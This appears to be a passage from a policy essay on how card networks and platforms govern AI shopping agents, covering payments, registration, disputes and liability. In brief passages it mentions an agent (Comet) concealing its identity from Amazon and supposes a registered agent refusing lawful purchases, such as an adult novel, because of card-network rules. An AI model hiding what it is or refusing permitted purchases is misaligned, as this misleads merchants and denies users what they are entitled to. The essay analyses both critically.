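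Amazon's security complaints may still be valid. It has to deal with stolen accounts and disputed orders, and an agent that hides what it is makes both harder to investigate. But courts are badly placed to separate the two motives. A judge hearing the contract claims would ask whether someone accepted the terms and broke them, and would have little reason to ask why Amazon wrote them. Competition law does cover a dominant company's conduct, but American courts generally let even dominant companies choose whom they deal with, apart from narrow exceptions.

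A small hotel can reasonably turn away any agent, because travellers have other hotels and the hotel has no agent of its own to favour. Amazon is in a different position. It should be able to require agents to identify themselves and protect passwords, provided it holds its own agent, Alexa for Shopping, to equivalent standards. But someone without a stake in the outcome should be able to review and overrule its decision on whether a competing agent may buy anything at all, as a bank's regulator can in Europe. Perplexity's refusal to identify Comet is hard to defend in general, but under Amazon's present terms an agent that identifies itself only becomes easier to block. If Amazon promised to admit any agent that met published security conditions, Perplexity would have much less reason to hide Comet's identity.

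## Card networks' rules for agents that buy

AI agents usually pay with their user's card, so Visa and Mastercard have set conditions for purchases made by software. Unlike Amazon, they seldom need a court to enforce their rules, because they can fine a bank that breaks them or exclude it from the network.

### How the rule book reaches a shop

When the traveller pays the Lisbon hotel by card, the issuer is the bank that gave the traveller the card, and the acquirer is the bank that collects card payments for the hotel. A payment processor such as Stripe often stands between the acquirer and the hotel. The network, Visa or Mastercard, connects the two banks and writes the rules, but it usually has no contract with the traveller or the hotel.

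Instead, it binds the banks. Under Mastercard's rules (2026), each bank is responsible to the network and to all the other banks for the transactions it brings in. Mastercard can audit a bank at the bank's expense, charge it for breaches, impose special terms or require it to leave. The acquirer protects itself by writing the same rules into its contract with the processor, and the processor writes them into its contract with the hotel.

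Under these rules, a business can lose access to a card network within days. Since 24 July 2026, according to Corepay's *Mastercard's New Scam Merchant Rules in 2026*, acquirers have had to investigate suspected scams within 72 hours, and processors must immediately stop any merchant found to be running one from taking Mastercard payments. One trigger for an investigation, listed in Checkout.com's *What changes is Mastercard making to its scam monitoring program*, is an approval rate below 30% over 72 hours in which the merchant processed more than 25 purchases. If a small hotel got 30 booking attempts in a weekend and issuers declined 22 of them because they came from unfamiliar agents, its approval rate would be 27%. The hotel could then face an investigation even though neither it nor its guests had done anything wrong.

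Banks have some recourse under Mastercard's rules, which include a review process for non-compliance. A bank can also sue, though outside Europe only in two New York courts. A merchant is not a party to those rules and has to complain to its acquirer or processor. It may not know every rule that affects it, because Visa (2024) omits proprietary information and some security details from the public version of its rule book.

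### Registration, consent and spending limits

Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. For the travel company's booking agent, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The company joins Visa's programme, obtains approval for its product, and meets certification and security requirements.
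2. It enters the agent in the Visa Agent Registry Service. Visa uses the entry to check the agent's signature before releasing a payment credential.
3. The traveller adds a card and consents to the agent's using it. Visa creates a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent.
4. The traveller sets the terms, such as a limit of 500 euros and hotels only, and confirms them with a passkey, typically by unlocking a phone.
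5. The agent signs its request to the hotel, much as it would for Cloudflare's filter, and pays with the token. If the price is above the limit, the system should reject the payment.

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that Visa also requires the company to verify the user's instruction, enforce matching limits and keep the details of each transaction. Mastercard's scheme, Agent Pay, works similarly. PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people* reports that agents must register before they can pay, and Mastercard's *Agentic commerce framework* describes the data that accompany a purchase.

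| | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents can pay | Those in Visa's registry, from approved companies | Those that Mastercard has verified |
| Payment credential | A token tied to one agent | An "agentic token" with controls on its use |
| Record of consent | The user's payment instructions, confirmed with a passkey | The contents of the cart, the spending limit and how long the permission lasts |
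| Public rules on agents | Express provisions since April 2026 | No mention in the processing rules that spring |

The last row comes from *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons. However, Mastercard hardly needs a rule that mentions agents, because its general rules give it sole control over the ranges of numbers from which issuers get tokens. For payments from phones, an issuer must already refuse to create a token for any company that Mastercard has not approved.

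Both schemes are in use. On 2 July 2026 Visa announced live agent purchases from independent European merchants. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter article, counts more than 30 issuers and four merchants, including the travel site lastminute.com. Visa's *Security and Trust* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity as partners. Perplexity is therefore a Visa partner while Amazon is suing it over how its agent shops.

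A traveller can give a card number to an unregistered agent, but the payment may well fail. Issuers often check online purchases with 3-D Secure, a system that analyses signals such as the buyer's device and typing rhythm. FBT Gibbons explains that the system flags an agent running in a data centre as suspicious and then requires a fingerprint or a code sent by text message, neither of which the agent can supply. A developer who refuses to register an agent with the networks must therefore accept that many of its purchases will fail.

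### A disputed booking

Registration helps show that an agent had permission to buy, but not that it bought sensibly. Suppose an American traveller asks a registered agent for three nights in Lisbon for under 500 euros. The agent knows the traveller's flight lands at 11 p.m., but it uses a credit card to book a non-refundable room for 480 euros at a guesthouse whose reception closes at 10 p.m. It followed every recorded instruction but still made a bad booking. Goodwin describes a similar case in which an agent buys a connecting flight with only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger could argue that a usable ticket was an unspoken condition.

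If the guesthouse pays 1.5% in card fees, it receives 472.80 euros. The traveller notices the problem the next day, and the guesthouse refuses to cancel. The dispute then moves along the chain:

1. The traveller complains to the issuer, which has to classify the complaint. TinyFish found no public dispute code at either network for an agent's mistake.
2. A claim that the payment was unauthorised would probably fail. Under Visa's rules, as TinyFish quotes them, the cardholder answers for the agent "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".
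3. The traveller therefore claims that the room was not what the agent had agreed to buy. If the issuer accepts this, it refunds the 480 euros and recovers them from the acquirer through a chargeback, the forced reversal of a card payment.
4. The acquirer takes the 480 euros from the guesthouse and adds a handling charge of, say, 20 euros.
5. The guesthouse can contest the chargeback with its booking record and published check-in times.

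The guesthouse has the better argument, since it offered the room it had advertised. If it loses, and nobody returns the original card fee, it will have paid 27.20 euros and earned nothing from the sale. It will be 500 euros worse off than if the booking had stood, unless it can sell the room again. Spending an hour of somebody's time to contest a claim is worthwhile for 480 euros, but probably not for a 30-euro dinner.

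Different facts would put the loss on someone else:

| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief used the agent, but the token and authentication were valid | The issuer |
| A thief used a stolen card number through an unregistered agent, without authentication | The guesthouse |
| The agent kept to its instructions but booked a useless room | The traveller or the guesthouse, depending on how the issuer classifies the claim |
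| The agent spent 620 euros because its developer had recorded the limit wrongly | Unsettled, though the traveller could sue the developer |

The first row follows *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* by Suresh, who runs agent payments at the processor Worldpay. The second follows Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), which explains that the merchant ultimately bears such losses unless it can prove authorisation. For mistakes short of fraud, Suresh finds no clear answer in any network's framework and warns that issuers tend to side with the cardholder when there is no record of the instruction.

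In both of the last two rows, the agent's developer made the mistake, but no network rule yet shifts the loss to the developer. Goodwin notes that large merchants can negotiate contracts that shift it, while small ones generally lack the bargaining power. American Express has promised to cover its cardholders' purchases through registered agents, but that promise does not determine what the merchant loses.

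### What the law gives the cardholder

A card network cannot remove rights that Congress has given cardholders. But American law protects credit and debit card users differently, and buying through agents increases the difference.

Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions. The regulation also lets cardholders dispute charges for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The traveller used this right against the guesthouse, and cardholders keep it whatever Visa's rules provide about responsibility for agents.

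Regulation E covers debit cards. If a consumer gives an agent the means to pay, the law presumes that the agent's payments are authorised, even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer wanted. In an example from FBT Gibbons, an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, and the consumer would probably have no claim against the bank under Regulation E.

The networks' voluntary promises only partly fill this gap. Mastercard requires issuers to offer a dispute procedure and forbids them to hold a careful cardholder liable for an unauthorised transaction. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the American retail banks' trade body, notes that the networks give cardholders more protection than federal law requires. But a promise about unauthorised payments is little help to someone who authorised the agent and regrets what it did.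 The association found that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on the question.

European law could cause the opposite problem. Its customer authentication rules protect people so strictly that, as Suresh observes, they can stop an agent from completing a purchase. Visa says the passkeys used in its July purchases support compliance with those rules.

### The removal of games from Steam and itch.io

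The card networks' schemes for agents are too new to have produced a well-documented exclusion, so their treatment of adult video games in 2025 is better evidence of how someone at the bottom of the payment chain can contest a decision.

That July, Valve removed a number of adult games from Steam, its game store. 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* reports that Valve banned "certain kinds of adult content" in new guidelines and attributed the ban to the standards of payment processors and financial institutions. A week later itch.io, a store popular with independent developers, hid its adult games from search. The pressure on payment companies had started with Collective Shout, an Australian anti-pornography group.

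Mastercard denied responsibility in a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down*, saying that it had "not evaluated any game" or required restrictions on game sites, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly and had dealt instead with the processors and their acquiring banks. Valve had told the processors that its policy since 2018 was to distribute legal games. According to Valve, the processors rejected this answer, citing Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 and possible harm to Mastercard's brand. Itch.io named PayPal and Stripe as its processors and suspended payments through Stripe for adult content.

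Rule 5.12.7 forbids merchants from submitting a transaction that is illegal or that may, "in the sole discretion of the Corporation", damage Mastercard's goodwill. Its examples include images of non-consensual sexual behaviour in a work without serious artistic value, and it also covers anything else Mastercard considers unacceptable. The rule therefore covers lawful sales, so Mastercard's statement is a misleading description of its rules.

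Both accounts of the events could still be accurate. An acquirer that ignores complaints risks a penalty from Mastercard, and because the standard is Mastercard's own opinion, the acquirer must guess what Mastercard would object to. It can be cautious without receiving an order about any game. Other processors evidently guessed differently, since a trade association for game developers recommended two, Verotel and CCBill, that took major cards and were less averse to adult content.

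This left no one clearly responsible for the decision when a developer's game disappeared. The developer had a contract with the store, which blamed its processor. The processor cited Mastercard's rule, and Mastercard replied that it had not evaluated any game. Mastercard's review process did not help, because it is for banks that Mastercard has found in breach, and a game could be removed without any bank being in breach. Even Valve, one of the world's largest game sellers, could not get Mastercard to answer its questions.

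### From games to agents

The game dispute was about what merchants sold rather than who bought it, and neither network appears to have expelled a lawful agent so far. A developer whom Visa refused to register would also know who had refused, which is a better position than the game developers had. Visa could improve that position by promising in the registration contract to give reasons for a refusal and offer an independent review.

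But Rule 5.12.7 applies to any Mastercard transaction, including one made by an agent. Registration also gives the networks influence over buyers as well as sellers. A company that depends on its registration has a reason to stop its agent from buying anything that might embarrass Visa or Mastercard. The agent might refuse to buy a lawful adult novel even from a bookshop whose acquirer has no objection. The user would see only the refusal and might never learn that a card network's rule was the reason.

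### Losses, reputation and lawful purchases

Banks have a reasonable argument for letting the card networks set these rules. The Consumer Bankers Association says that private network rules and federal law helped card payments flourish, and it suggests similar rules for everyone involved in agent payments. A stronger version of this argument is that the networks bear the losses when purchases go wrong, so they have good reason to set sound standards.

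The evidence does not support the stronger claim. Constantine Cannon's *Payments News Update* (2025) cites Federal Reserve figures showing that merchants bore 49.9% of debit card fraud losses in 2023, up from 46.9% in 2021. The banks' share fell from 33.4% to 28.3%, and cardholders presumably bore most of the rest. Mastercard's rules also require banks to compensate Mastercard for claims that arise from how it interprets or enforces those rules.

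The networks do risk their reputation. This gives them a useful incentive to prevent fraud, because people who fear theft will stop using cards. The incentive supports requirements such as registration, spending limits and records of consent, which the networks probably understand better than a legislature does. It is less reliable for preventing agents' mistakes, since a network earns fees from additional purchases while merchants and cardholders argue over the mistaken ones.

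Concern for reputation is a poor guide to lawful but unpopular purchases. If a network keeps 15 cents of every $100 spent, a group of adult games with sales of $1 million a year would earn it $1,500. That is too little to justify a week of bad press, so the network has good reason to exclude the games even though their developers may lose their livelihoods. The objection to the networks is therefore convincing for rules like 5.12.7, though it does not discredit their security rules. A list of prohibited sales, with reasons and an appeal for the merchant, would protect the Mastercard brand nearly as well as a rule based on Mastercard's "sole discretion".

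Competition law limits the networks' rules, but slowly. In November 2025 Visa and Mastercard agreed to loosen their "honor all cards" rules, which required a merchant that took any of their credit cards to take them all. Bloomberg Law's *Visa Fee Deal Tests If Retailers Will Really Deny Premium Cards* (2025) reports that the proposed settlement would end more than 20 years of litigation with retailers. The settlement concerns which cards a shop must accept and gives agents no right to pay. If a network turned away a developer, the developer would normally have to show harm to competition as well as to its own business. The networks' control of tokens might strengthen the developer's case. Mastercard generally forbids linking one of its card numbers to a rival network's token, which could make it harder for an agent to choose the cheapest way to pay.

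Agents can also pay without cards. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase has a protocol called x402 that lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Payments settle instantly, and no acquirer can refuse one to protect Mastercard's brand. But FBT Gibbons points out that x402 has no chargebacks, so if the agent booked the guesthouse this way, the traveller would have to persuade the guesthouse to return the 480 euros.
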